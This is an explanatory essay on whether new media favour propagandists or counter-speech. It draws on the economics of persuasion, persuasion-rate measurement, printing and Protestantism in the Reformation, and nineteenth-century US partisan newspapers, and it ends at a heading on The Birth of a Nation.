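# Do new media technologies favour propagandists or counter-speech? The historical evidence, from print to AI

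## The question, the equal-access argument and how media effects are measured

Propaganda is organised mass persuasion for a cause. The word often suggests lying, but this definition includes campaigns that persuade with accurate information. When they were new, print, newspapers, film, radio, television, the internet and now conversational AI have each raised the fear that a few skilled propagandists would capture the public, and the hope that their opponents could use the medium just as well. Historians, economists and political scientists have measured enough cases, from Reformation pamphlets to AI chatbots, to compare both expectations with what happened.

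Technology alone does not determine whether a new medium favours propagandists or counter-speech. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, found that radio slowed the growth of the Nazi vote until January 1933, while the Weimar government controlled the programmes. Radio then increased the Nazi vote at the election five weeks after Hitler became chancellor and took over the stations, although the transmitters had hardly changed.

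Counter-speech means messages that answer propaganda and aim at the same audience. Counter-mobilisation means any organised response, including counter-speech, protests, boycotts, bans and rival campaigns. The difference matters when interpreting evidence, since a campaign may fail because it lost the argument or because the owner of a hall refused to host it.

Neither label implies that the speaker is right or wrong. A challenger's propaganda is often counter-speech against an incumbent. In a one-party state, the police consider an illegal leaflet propaganda, but a reader who has only ever seen the official newspaper may find in it the first reply to that newspaper. So evidence that propaganda works can also suggest that counter-speech can work, provided that outsiders can use the medium.

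### Why equal access might be enough

The equal-access argument holds that if both sides can use a medium on equal terms, their effects roughly cancel or the better case wins. If the effects cancel, public opinion ends up about where it began, right or wrong, even if each side's messages work very well, whereas a win for the better case would move opinion towards the truth.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of open debate. Mill argued that a silenced opinion may be true, or may hold a part of the truth that the received view lacks, and that even a false opinion does some good by forcing people to remember why they believe the true one. But he called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" people repeat to one another. He thought truth's real advantage was that people would keep rediscovering it over the ages. He also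 worried about how quickly speech could lead to harm. In his view, a newspaper should be free to print that corn-dealers starve the poor, but saying so to an angry crowd outside a corn-dealer's house may deserve punishment.

The American version comes from Justice Louis Brandeis. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld Anita Whitney's conviction under a state law against criminal syndicalism, for helping to organise a communist party. Brandeis voted to uphold it too, but wrote a separate opinion defending free speech. He wrote that "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence" where discussion has time to expose a falsehood, a condition easily left out when the line is quoted.

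Economists have since turned parts of this intuition into theorems that state exactly what must hold. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies a decision maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision. Those people can withhold facts but cannot falsify them. Suppose a seller keeps quiet about a car's fuel consumption. A buyer who knows that the figure exists, and that the seller wants a sale, will assume the worst. A seller with a middling figure therefore does better to show it, and in the end only the seller of the car with the worst fuel consumption has no reason to disclose it. The buyer's suspicion is enough to bring this about, even without a rival seller. A naive or ill-informed buyer lacks this protection, and competition does not generally provide it, since two sellers may want to keep quiet about the same thing. Competition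 makes up for the buyer's naivety when the sellers' interests conflict so sharply that whatever one wants to hide, the other wants to reveal.

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) models persuaders who choose what to find out. Each one commissions a test, sees the result in private and reports to a listener, who knows which tests everyone ran and can verify the reports. A persuader can always add to the information the others provide but can never take any away, so no outcome is stable if some persuader would gain from the listener knowing more. Adding persuaders, ending collusion among them or setting their interests further apart therefore never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative. If some persuaders have directly opposed interests, the listener learns everything, given a technical condition on how their payoffs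 vary with the listener's beliefs. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) tested a related set-up in the laboratory, with either one persuader or two who spoke in turn, and the pair revealed more in total.

This supports the argument, but it rests on strong assumptions. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, tests are free, persuaders can run any test they like, everyone starts from the same beliefs, and nobody can forge a result. When economists instead let persuaders misreport with some difficulty or penalty, they find equilibria in which rivals pass on only part of what they know. In most propaganda, forging is easy. The models also assume that the listener hears every persuader, but a town may have only one newspaper, and television viewers can change the channel.

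### When more speech misfires

Glaeser and Sunstein (2014), in *Does More Speech Correct Falsehoods?*, treated Brandeis's sentence as an empirical claim and doubted it. Much of their evidence came from the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who in 2010 published an experiment about the Iraq war. Participants read a mock news article in which President George W. Bush defended the war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some then read about the Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who did not. Researchers call this backfire, an effect opposite to the one the sender intended.

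Balanced information could also push people apart. Glaeser and Sunstein cite an experiment by Kahan and colleagues (2007) on nanotechnology, a subject on which few Americans had views. Among people given only a brief description, 61% of free-marketeers and 61% of egalitarians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among people who read a balanced account of risks and benefits, 86% of free-marketeers thought so, but only 23% of egalitarians did.

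Glaeser and Sunstein show that this can happen without wishful thinking. Suppose honest messengers announce a fact only when it is true, while deceivers announce it only when it is false and they need people to believe it. Two listeners both think the fact is as likely as not, but one puts the chance that this messenger is honest at 80% and the other at 20%. When they hear the announcement, the trusting listener should move from 50% to 80%, and the suspicious one from 50% to 20%. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Glaeser and Sunstein call this Asymmetric Bayesianism, after Bayes's rule for updating probabilities. Their remedy is the "surprising validator", a speaker whom the audience trusts and would have expected to take the other side.

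Backfire does not seem to be the usual response to a correction. If it were, counter-speech would be worse than silence. *Processing political misinformation* (2017) reports that Nyhan and Reifler's own second attempt, in 2006, failed to reproduce their Iraq result, and that conservatives who read the correction updated in the right direction. The paper's own two experiments produced no backfire among people whose politics the correction offended. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) reran an earlier vaccine study that had reported backfire, using several questions per belief instead of one because single questions are often unreliable. The backfire did not reappear. Nyhan (2024), in *uncertain podcast on backfire effect persistence*, refers readers to his own article, "Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions". Glaeser and Sunstein themselves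 allowed that in most cases shared information brings beliefs together.

The less dramatic finding that corrections work only partly has held up better, and it means that whoever speaks first keeps a small advantage even after a successful reply. *Does truth matter to voters?*, from 2018, describes an experiment by Ecker and colleagues in which participants read that police suspected Aboriginal Australians of robbing a liquor store, and then that police no longer did. Most participants could recall the retraction, but some of them still thought the shop owner had trouble understanding the robbers because they spoke an Aboriginal language, a detail the report never mentioned.

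### The four conditions

Together, the arguments and objections show that symmetric access requires four things: both sides must be able to publish (entry), the audience must hear both (attention), each exposure to either side must move people equally (effect), and the reply must come soon enough to matter (timing).

The economic models assume entry, because they fix the set of persuaders in advance. In practice, entry depends on the state, network, platform or AI company that decides what a medium carries (the gatekeeper). Attention is harder to secure, because no law can make people listen. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* reviews evidence that people seek out messages that fit their beliefs and avoid the rest, that social media make this easier, and that corrections therefore have trouble reaching the people they are meant for. Equal airtime can therefore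 give both sides entry and still leave one of them talking to its own supporters.

The effect condition can fail in either direction. The first version of a story may stick, as in the robbery experiment, or a trusted speaker may need only one sentence where an opponent needs an hour. Brandeis wrote the timing condition into his opinion, and Mill illustrated it with the crowd at the corn-dealer's door. An election sets a deadline for everyone, so a reply that would have persuaded voters by May cannot affect a vote held in April.

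Attention and effect can make up for each other. A side with half its rival's audience has the same total influence if each of its messages moves listeners twice as much. But neither attention nor effect can make up for a lack of entry or poor timing, because even a superb argument has no influence if nobody can publish it or it arrives after the vote.

### Signal-strength studies

Comparing listeners with non-listeners is a poor way to measure a broadcast's effect, because people choose their programmes and a party's supporters are the most likely to tune in to its speeches. The signal-strength study avoids this problem by comparing places with good and bad reception. Two villages might have the same mix of farmers, churches and past votes, but one gets a clear signal while the other is behind a ridge. If their votes diverge once the broadcasts begin, the broadcasts are the likely reason.

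Researchers calculate the signal. Adena and colleagues entered the location, frequency and power of every German transmitter into the Irregular Terrain Model, an engineering formula that predicts how well a signal carries over a given landscape. Because much of Germany is flat, they had to rely on distance from the transmitter as well as hills. But engineers put transmitters near big cities, and cities vote differently from villages. The researchers therefore compared places within the same region and adjusted for population, distance to the nearest large town, occupations, unemployment and earlier votes.

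They also checked whether signal strength predicted outcomes it could not have caused. Radio carried no party politics in the 1928 campaign, so later reception should not have affected votes in that election or earlier ones. Of 120 such checks, one was significant at the 1% level, four at the 5% level and ten at the 10% level. Chance alone would produce about one, six and twelve.

The method's weak point is that people who could receive broadcasts did not necessarily listen to them. By 1934 the German signal was strong enough for high-quality reception in areas holding 70% of the population, but only a third of households had a set. Subscriptions rose with signal strength only between two thresholds. Below the lower one, reception was too poor to listen to, and above the upper one, a stronger signal made no difference. In 1930, when the subscription rate averaged about 19%, a signal one standard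 deviation stronger was associated with a rate only 2.8 percentage points higher. Subscriptions are also an imperfect measure of listening, because several people usually shared a set and some listeners dodged the fee.

The effect of living within range is therefore smaller than the effect of listening, so researchers scale it up using an estimate of how many extra people tuned in. Conversation distorts the result, because if a listener repeats the speech to a neighbour who has no set, the method credits the neighbour's change of vote to the listener. The method also compares places, so it misses anything a broadcast does to the whole country at once, such as frightening a rival party into changing its platform.

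### Changed minds and changed expectations

Votes and violence can change without persuasion, which changes people's beliefs or attitudes about the matter itself. In a coordination effect, people act differently because they learn what others will do or what will go unpunished. When a state broadcaster calls for a boycott of certain shops, for example, people who already disliked the owners learn that thousands of others heard the same call and that the police will probably stand aside.

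Counter-speech works much better against persuasion than against propaganda that changes what people expect of their neighbours and the police. An argument can rebut a claim, but even if everybody privately accepts the rebuttal, their expectations of others stay the same. To change those expectations, a reply has to be public enough that people know others have heard it, or it has to come with protection.

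Persuasion and coordination are hard to tell apart in data, because both can raise the same count of votes or attacks. Adena and colleagues looked for a case where the two should have opposite effects. If anti-Semitic broadcasts only signalled that certain acts would go unpunished, they should not have reduced those acts anywhere. A fall in places where the population was historically not anti-Semitic therefore suggests that listeners there rejected the message. Adena and colleagues conclude only that at least part of the effect was persuasion or its reverse. How much of the rest was coordination is still unknown.

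### The persuasion rate

To compare a leaflet with a television channel, researchers need a common unit. The most widely used one is the persuasion rate, which Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced in a 2007 study of the American cable channel Fox News. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, then applied it across the field. It estimates the share of people whom a message wins over, among those it reaches who were not already convinced:

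f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here T is the treatment group, such as towns with good reception, and C is the control group. eT and eC are the shares of the two groups that receive the message, and yT and yC are the shares that adopt the behaviour in question, such as voting for a party. y0 is the share that would have adopted it without the message. When researchers cannot observe y0, they usually use yC instead, which is safe if hardly anyone in the control group heard the message or if the message had little effect.

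The formula assumes that the adopters in any group are the people who would have adopted anyway, plus a fraction f of those who heard the message and still needed convincing. For the treatment group, this gives yT = y0 + eT × f × (1 − y0), and likewise for the control group. Subtracting the control equation from the treatment equation, solving for f and multiplying by 100 gives the formula.

Suppose a party's vote is 2 percentage points higher in towns that can receive its station, the share of people who listen to it is 20 points higher there, and 40% would have voted for the party anyway. Dividing 0.02 by 0.20 gives 0.10. Only 60% of people were left to convince, so dividing again by 0.60 gives 0.167, a persuasion rate of about 17%. The rate is much higher than the two-point gain because few people were both listening and open to conversion. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give a more extreme example,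 in which mailers reach 10% of a group in which 80% already vote and raise turnout by one point, for a persuasion rate of 50%.

The same arithmetic shows what it would mean for the two sides' messages to "cancel". Suppose everyone supports side A or side B, each side persuades 10% of the opponents it reaches, and their messages work independently. If the public is evenly split and each side reaches half of it, each wins 2.5 points from the other and overall support doesn't change. If A reaches 60% and B only 20%, A wins 3 points and loses 1, a net gain of 2, although its messages are no more persuasive. If each side again reaches half the public but A starts with 30% support, A wins 3.5 points and loses 1.5, because it has 70% of the public left to convince and B has only 30%. Equal reach and equal persuasiveness therefore leave overall support unchanged only when opinion is already evenly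 divided. Otherwise they help the smaller side, whatever the merits of its case.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

DellaVigna and Gentzkow's own compilation is a good place to see the trouble. These are some of the rates they calculated for attempts to influence American voters:

| Message | Behaviour counted | Time allowed | Extra share exposed | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder card, Chicago, 1924 | Registering to vote | A few days | 100% | 13.4% |
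| Doorstep canvassing, New Haven, 1998 | Voting | A few days | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| One to three mailed cards, New Haven, 1998 | Voting | A few days | Unknown, taken as 100% | At least 1.0% |
| Youth Vote phone calls, four cities, 2000 | Voting | A few days | 73.7% | 20.4% |
| Phone calls to 18–30-year-olds, two cities, 2000 | Voting | A few days | 41.4% | 4.5% |
| Free ten-week *Washington Post* subscription, 2005 | Democratic vote, as stated in a survey | Two months | 94% | 19.5% |
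| Fox News on local cable, 1996–2000 | Republican vote share | Up to four years | 3.7% | 11.6% |

Getting a supporter to the polls is different from converting an opponent, but the formula treats both as adopting a behaviour. Because it counts what people do, it also does not separate coordination from persuasion. The studies measure effects over periods ranging from days to years, and a rate measured after a few days cannot show how much of the effect later fades. Even phone calls in the same election year produced rates of 20.4% in one set of cities and 4.5% in another.

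Errors in measuring exposure cause even more difficulty, because exposure is in the denominator. With an exposure gap as small as the one for Fox News, miscounting viewers by one percentage point would shift the persuasion rate by more than a fifth. The method of calculation matters as well. Fox News raised the Republican vote share from 56.0% to 56.4%, which gives a rate of about 25% when put straight into the formula. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report 11.6% because they use a separate method for vote shares.

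They do not claim that the rate is constant. It depends on the quality of the message, the sender's incentives and the audience's prior beliefs. It also measures the average effect of a campaign, so it is a poor guide to what one more broadcast would add. Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, describes the wider literature as fragmented, "with few generalizable findings".

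The method used to estimate a rate also determines which of the four conditions it provides evidence about. In a survey experiment, researchers show recruited participants a message and then question them. This guarantees exposure, so the experiment can measure the message's effect but not whether people would pay attention to it if they were free to turn away. A field experiment randomises messages in people's ordinary lives, where they can throw a leaflet away, so it usually yields smaller changes.

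Comparisons are safest within a single study, where the town, the election and the outcome are the same. The New Haven experiment allows such a comparison, but even there the rate for mailed cards is a minimum, because nobody knows how many recipients read them. The cards raised turnout from 42.2% to 42.8%. Their rate would match the canvassers' 15.6% if only about 7% of recipients had looked at them.

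## Print in the German Reformation, 1517–1555

Nobody can calculate a persuasion rate for the Reformation, because there is no record of who read what or what readers believed beforehand. But historians can count pamphlets and check which towns became Protestant, and economists have looked for chance events that gave some towns more printing than others.

In October 1517 Martin Luther, a theology professor in the small Saxon town of Wittenberg, circulated ninety-five theses against the Catholic Church's sale of indulgences, which promised buyers relief from punishment for their sins. The dispute led to a break with Rome and divided the Holy Roman Empire, a collection of principalities and self-governing cities that covered most of German-speaking Europe. The Peace of Augsburg (1555) ended this phase of the conflict by letting most rulers choose their territory's religion. Historians call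 Luther's early supporters Evangelicals and their successors Protestants.

Luther's pamphlets were the propaganda and the Catholic replies were the counter-speech, even though the Church held the power. The Church also had more experience with print. Pettegree (2017), in *Print and the Reformation*, estimates that half of all books published between 1450 and 1520 were biblical texts, sermons, liturgical books or devotional tracts. Printers valued indulgence campaigns most because they required thousands of certificates. Melchior Lotter of Leipzig printed the confessors' manual for the campaign that provoked Luther, and later the first Catholic attack on Luther. In 1519 he sent his son to Wittenberg to print for Luther.

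### A medium that spread by copying

A pamphlet consisted of a few sheets of paper, each folded twice to make eight pages, with no hard cover. The historian Hans-Joachim Köhler led a project in Tübingen to collect every surviving German pamphlet from 1500 to 1530. According to *Printing, Propaganda, and Martin Luther* (Edwards 1994), more than half of the pamphlets collected had sixteen pages or fewer, and the average was about thirty-two. Köhler put the price of an average pamphlet at about eight pennies, a third of a journeyman's daily wage or the price of a hen.

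Carting books overland was expensive and copyright did not exist, so pamphlets usually travelled as single copies, which local printers reprinted. Pettegree says that a printer could set the text and have it on the streets within two days. As a result, Luther lost control of his texts. According to Bagchi's *Printing, Propaganda, and Public Opinion*, he complained in 1525 that printers worked so fast that he no longer recognised his books when they came back to him.

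Köhler estimated that presses in the German-speaking lands issued about 10,000 pamphlet editions between 1500 and 1530, nearly three quarters of them in 1520–1526. In those seven years annual output was 55 times its level before 1518. Printers also shifted from Latin to German, going from about three Latin pamphlets for every German one in 1519 to nine German ones for every Latin one by 1522. Luther wrote about a fifth of the thirty-year total. Between 1518 and 1525 his German works went through 1,465 printings, compared with 807 for the next seventeen Evangelical authors combined.

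### The Catholic reply

Edwards counted at least 2,551 printings of Luther's German works between 1518 and 1544, excluding his Bible translations. This is about five times the 514 he counted for all the Catholic controversialists together. The comparison favours Luther, however, because his total includes sermons and devotional works, while the Catholic total covers only works of controversy.

Edwards puts the ratio of Luther's anti-Catholic printings to Catholic printings at about five to three, but his figures do not quite agree with each other. He gives 875 anti-Catholic printings in his text but 1,028 in his tabulation, and his count of 514 Catholic printings covers only 1518–1539, with another 34 by 1544. The tabulated figures give a ratio of nearly two to one.

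The totals also hide how much the balance changed over time. These are Edwards's tabulated counts:

| Years | Luther in German, all works | Luther in German, anti-Catholic works | Catholic controversialists in German | Catholic controversialists in Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1518–1524 | 1,310 | 544 | 122 | 174 |
| 1525–1529 | 560 | 163 | 188 | 194 |
| 1530–1534 | 326 | 159 | 110 | 137 |
| 1535–1539 | 200 | 102 | 94 | 142 |
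| 1540–1544 | 155 | 60 | 34 | 111 |

In the first seven years, Luther's anti-Catholic printings outnumbered the Catholic replies in German by more than four to one. From 1525 to 1539 the two were almost level, at 424 and 392. Other Evangelicals were also publishing, so the two camps were still not level, but the Catholic side was weakest at the start of the dispute.

Catholic controversialists wrote mostly for people who could read Latin. From 1518 to 1555, three in five Catholic controversial works were in Latin, while more than four in five of Luther's printings were in German. Catholic output in German recovered only around 1550, with 67 printings in 1550–1555.

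Part of the reason was that many churchmen disliked arguing about doctrine in front of lay people and saw Luther's readiness to do so as part of his offence. A Catholic who answered him in a cheap German pamphlet was also inviting ordinary readers to judge the dispute.

### Leipzig

Up to 1520, Leipzig was the leading producer of Luther's works, with 156 editions against 113 in Wittenberg. From 1521 Leipzig's ruler, the firmly Catholic Duke Georg of Saxony, forbade his printers to publish Evangelical writings and had them print Catholic rebuttals instead. Over the next five years the city produced 15 editions of Luther, while Wittenberg, which lay outside the duke's lands, produced 300.

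In the spring of 1524 the city council petitioned the duke on the printers' behalf. The council wrote that the printers were in danger of losing "house, home, and all their livelihood" because they could not print or sell anything new from Wittenberg or elsewhere, although customers were asking for it. They had more than enough Catholic treatises, but these were "desired by no one and cannot even be given away".

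The printers wanted the ban lifted, so they had reason to exaggerate. But they had lost their most profitable author, and they probably would not have complained if the Catholic trade had been making money. Of the four conditions for symmetric access, the Catholic side in Leipzig had entry, even a monopoly of it, but not attention.

The duke went on supporting Catholic authors anyway, and much of the Catholic reply written for ordinary German readers depended on his patronage. In the 1530s his two printing towns, Leipzig and Dresden, produced more than half of all Catholic controversial works in German. When he died in 1539 the duchy turned Evangelical, and neither town printed any more of them.

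### Readers and listeners

Perhaps 5% of people in the Empire and 30% of men in the towns could read, so some historians think print cannot have mattered much. The historian A. G. Dickens mocked the opposite view as "Justification by Print Alone", a play on Luther's doctrine of justification by faith alone.

Edwards argues that preachers, teachers and officials read pamphlets and then passed the message on by word of mouth. In 1523 the Strasbourg preacher Mattheus Zell published a book setting out Luther's teachings, and wrote that he had already taught its contents aloud to more than three thousand people. In the pamphlet dialogue *Karsthans*, the title character talks of having his son read books to him. Bagchi cites evidence that drinkers in Basel taverns heard improvised sermons from books, and notes that many pamphlets were written-up sermons, so they suited reading aloud. Pettegree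 doubts that such readings were common, because literate and illiterate people kept apart socially.

Preaching explains how pamphlets, a medium for a small minority, could reach everybody else, provided that somebody in the town with an audience found them convincing. It does not explain why the Evangelicals did better, because Catholic clergy had pulpits too.

Counts of editions cannot show how many people these works reached. Edwards assumed 1,000 copies per edition, which gives about six million copies of works by Luther, the other Evangelicals and their Catholic opponents, or one for every two people in the Empire. About half were by Luther, including his sermons and devotional works. If one person in twenty could read, these figures imply ten copies per reader, although Edwards and Bagchi both say twenty. Records of print runs survive for only a few hundred editions across Europe, so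 the 1,000 figure is uncertain. The edition counts also depend on which copies survived, and Bagchi warns that collectors may have kept Luther's works because he was famous and let his opponents' works be lost.

Editions could also go unsold, as the Leipzig petition shows, so the Catholic figures probably overstate how many people read the replies. Reprints are a better guide to demand, since a printer who reprints a work expects to sell it. Luther's works averaged almost six reprints per first edition up to 1525 and a little over three afterwards. But reprints don't show that a pamphlet changed minds, because some buyers may already have agreed with it.

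### Towns with a press and towns without

To find out whether printing changed people's religion, researchers need to compare towns that had different access to print but were otherwise equally inclined towards Luther. Comparing cities with and without a press doesn't work, because printers had settled in large towns and bishops' seats, where the Church was one of their best customers and reformers found it hard to win people over. Across Europe, cities that had a press by 1500 were if anything slightly less likely to turn Protestant than cities without one.

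Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014) got around this with a method related to the signal-strength study's, using distance from Mainz in place of distance from a transmitter. Johannes Gutenberg built the first European press in Mainz around 1450. A small group of craftsmen kept the technique for casting metal type secret, and his apprentices and partners carried it to nearby towns first. Towns close to Mainz were therefore more likely to have a press by 1500, for reasons unrelated to the dispute that began in 1517. Rubin used distance from Mainz to predict which towns would have presses, then tested whether the towns predicted to have them were more likely to become Protestant. Economists call this an instrumental-variable design.

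Rubin adjusted for distance to Wittenberg, because towns near Luther might have converted for that reason alone. He also adjusted for distance to Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement, and for population, universities, bishops and self-government. In his 2012 draft, a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 44 points in 1560 and 29 points in 1600. The abstract of the published version gives only the 1600 figure, as at least 29 points.

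Both sides could hire a printer, and the estimate measures the net effect of what they printed, so it bears directly on the equal-access argument. If their efforts had cancelled out, having a press should have made no difference to a town's religion.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Before Rubin used distance from Mainz in the analysis, the same adjustments gave estimates of about 9 points for 1560, 11 for 1600 and no clear effect for 1530. He attributes the rise in the estimates to the Church's early use of print, which had hidden the effect. With a different statistical model, the estimate for 1600 was negative but not distinguishable from zero. The design also cannot separate the effect of a surge in pamphlets from that of a slower change, in which decades of printing had produced a more independent-minded middle class. *A time to print, a time to reform* (Boerner,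 Rubin and Severgnini, 2021), which used a related method, also found that the press influenced the adoption of Protestantism.

### Towns with one printer and towns with several

Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, looked at how many printers a town had, which is closer to the question of who controlled the medium. At any time in the sixteenth century, about 40% of European printing towns had a single firm. Town councils at first opposed Luther, and they usually gave their valuable printing work to one favoured firm. A lone printer who published Luther might lose those orders, so the council could influence what was printed without banning anything. A second printer had less to lose and a reason to offer something different. When Lutheran writings reached Basel, where printers had made their living from scholarly books in Latin, Adam Petri cornered the local market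 in them.

*New Media and Market Structure* (2017), a preliminary draft, provides the most detailed estimates. Dittmar and Seabold classified religious works as Protestant or Catholic by the wording of their titles, a method that correctly identified the religion of known authors 86% of the time. They compared 191 German-speaking cities by the number of printing firms each had in 1508–1517. Within the same region, cities that had several firms in that period printed about 265 more Protestant works between 1518 and 1554 than cities that had one. The difference for Catholic works was about 3, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

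A lively, open-minded city might attract both printers and reformers, so Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers as a source of chance changes in the number of firms. A master printer's skills and contacts were hard to replace, and his death often broke up the local price-fixing agreement and let newcomers in. In Venice, for example, the two biggest printers formed a syndicate in 1480, but within a year both had died and it had dissolved. Deaths in 1508–1517 had the further advantage of coming before Luther published his theses, so nobody could have been reacting to him.

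Each printer's death in that decade went with about one additional firm. Judging only by the firms that these deaths brought in, each extra firm led to about 134 more Protestant works after 1517 and about 56 more Catholic ones, so competition increased Catholic printing too. Dittmar and Seabold acknowledge that they cannot always rule out an equal effect on both sides. Their figures may also overstate competition, because they count every firm active at any point in the decade. A printer who died and the newcomer who replaced him may count as two firms, even if the town never had two at once.

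Competition among printers seems to have mattered most where it was hardest to speak freely. In *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, Dittmar and Seabold (2015) found that it made the greatest difference to the spread of Protestant ideas in cities with the least legal independence from feudal lords. They also report, in an article for the LSE, that book prices fell by 25% when another firm entered a town.

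In the 2017 draft, cities with more Protestant output in 1518–1521 were more likely to pass a law establishing the Reformation by 1554. A difference of one standard deviation in output was associated with a chance 6 to 9 percentage points higher, though one of the four estimates was not statistically significant. Dittmar and Seabold call these results correlations, since a town that already leaned towards Luther would buy more of his pamphlets. Cities began passing such laws in the 1520s, and the number of cities with one levelled off in the 1540s, when war broke out between the emperor and the Protestant princes. Most of the cities that would pass such laws had done so by the time Catholic authors were again writing for ordinary Germans in any number.

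### Bans

Catholic rulers relied on prohibition at least as much as on argument. In 1521 the Edict of Worms outlawed Luther's books throughout the Empire, but printers issued 174 editions of his works that year and 390 in 1523. Bagchi explains that authorities used the edict against their religious opponents. Evangelical Strasbourg enforced it against a Catholic printer, Johann Grüninger, and Duke Georg enforced it against Evangelical printers. People were in serious danger if no government would protect them. Hans Hergot of Nuremberg, whom Luther had prosecuted for pirating his New Testament, printed a pamphlet describing a society without private property, and in 1527 he was executed at Duke Georg's instigation.

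Bans worked better where one ruler controlled the whole territory. In France, England and the Low Countries, printers had to disguise Luther's works as ordinary Catholic devotional books, and often left their own names off. Pettegree points out that the disguise worked so well that scholars have only recently recognised some of these books as Luther's. But readers could not easily rally to an unnamed author. By Luther's death in 1546, most of his followers in these countries had fled or conformed, and in the Low Countries the Habsburg authorities had burned many Protestants. The revival that followed drew on presses beyond those rulers' reach, including those in Geneva, from which pedlars carried John Calvin's books over the mountains into France.

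In 1559 Rome issued its own Index of Forbidden Books. In *Freedom of the Press?*, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021) combined data on the books Catholic censors banned with records of what printers published. They found that censorship reduced the printing of forbidden authors and slowed the spread of knowledge and the growth of cities.

### Witch-hunting manuals

Replies sometimes came late because hardly anyone dared to write them. The *Malleus Maleficarum*, or "Hammer of Witches", a manual for finding and prosecuting witches by the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer, was first published around 1487. *Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker and colleagues, 2024) compared the dates of witch trials in 553 cities between 1400 and 1679 with the publication of such manuals. Trials increased after new editions of the *Malleus*. They also spread from city to city,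 perhaps partly because town councils that had seen their neighbours hold trials knew they could do the same.

Critics could have used the same presses, but Kramer had argued that denying the reality of witchcraft was heresy. The physician Johann Weyer published his attack on the trials in 1563, more than seventy years after the *Malleus*. The Jesuit Friedrich Spee published his own attack anonymously in 1631, when the trials in parts of Germany were near their height.

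## Newspapers and film in the United States, 1869–1933

In the late nineteenth century, supporters of either main party could afford to start a newspaper in much of the United States, and many dailies openly backed the Republicans or the Democrats. For *Reconciliation Narratives* (2023), Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues searched an online archive that holds around 3,760 newspapers from more than a thousand counties for the 1910s alone. Film was much harder to enter, because anyone who wanted to answer one film with another needed a producer, a distributor and theatre owners willing to show it.

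### Partisan newspapers and the vote

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2011), in *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, collected data on the openings and closures of US daily newspapers from 1869 to 2004, and concentrated on the years up to 1928. Towns that gained a newspaper were often growing, and growth can itself change how people vote. Because towns grow gradually but newspapers open or close on particular dates, the economists looked for changes in voting that coincided with an opening or closure, and allowed for existing trends.

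Gentzkow and colleagues estimated that one additional newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points in presidential and congressional elections. Most of the effect came from a market's first paper, and a second or third added significantly less. They found no evidence that partisan papers changed the parties' shares of the vote, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects. They also found no clear evidence that newspapers systematically helped or hurt incumbents.

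Neither party gained, as the equal-access argument predicts. But the economists also found that a new Republican paper did not raise the Republican vote, which it should have done by upsetting the balance if rival papers had been cancelling each other out.

### Readers who already agreed

Perhaps partisan papers failed to move votes because their buyers already supported the party. Using data from 1924, when many papers still declared a party affiliation and many towns had competing dailies, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014) found in *Competition and Ideological Diversity* that households preferred like-minded news. Publishers catered to this preference. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research digest, *Competition and Ideological Diversity among Newspapers* (2012), a new paper was 23 percentage points more likely to be Republican in a market with 10 percentage points more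 Republicans.

Publishers also used politics to set themselves apart from competitors. If a town already had a strong Republican daily, a newcomer could do better by selling to the Democrats. Gentzkow and colleagues modelled how publishers chose their markets and parties, and concluded that competition increased the range of political views on offer, although the market still supplied less diversity than would have been best. Competition therefore made Democrats in a Republican town more likely to have their own paper, but it gave Republicans there no more reason to read it.

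A newspaper can change few votes if most of its readers already support its party. Suppose a new Republican daily reaches a fifth of a county's voters, and nine in ten of its readers are already Republicans. Only 2% of voters are then readers it could convert. If it wins over one in ten of them, the Republican share of the vote rises by 0.2 points.

The 2011 result therefore still holds as an estimate of what happened when a partisan newspaper opened and people could choose what to read. Republican papers tended to open in Republican places, which, if it distorted the estimate at all, would probably have made them look more persuasive than they were. Both parties could open newspapers, but neither party's papers drew many readers from the other side, so the result cannot show how Democrats would have responded if they had read Republican papers every day.

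### Governing parties and the press

A party that controlled a state government could have tried to skew this market towards friendly papers, for example by giving them official printing contracts. Gentzkow, Petek and colleagues (2015), in *Do Newspapers Serve the State?*, tested whether governing parties succeeded between 1869 and 1928. They tracked the openings, closures, circulation, prices, length and content of Republican and Democratic dailies as control of state governments changed hands. They also compared states where a party narrowly won the governorship with states where it narrowly lost, which should otherwise be similar, and made the same comparison for legislatures with small majorities.

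Neither method showed that the party in power changed the balance between Republican and Democratic papers, and the estimates ruled out even modest effects. The exception was the South during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War (1861–1865) when Republicans governed the defeated Confederate states with the support of newly enfranchised Black voters. Republican governments there supported friendly papers with public printing work, while most white readers and advertisers shunned them. When the Democrats regained power, the papers lost that income and many closed. Duke Georg's Catholic printers in Leipzig had similarly depended on their ruler.

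### The Birth of a Nation

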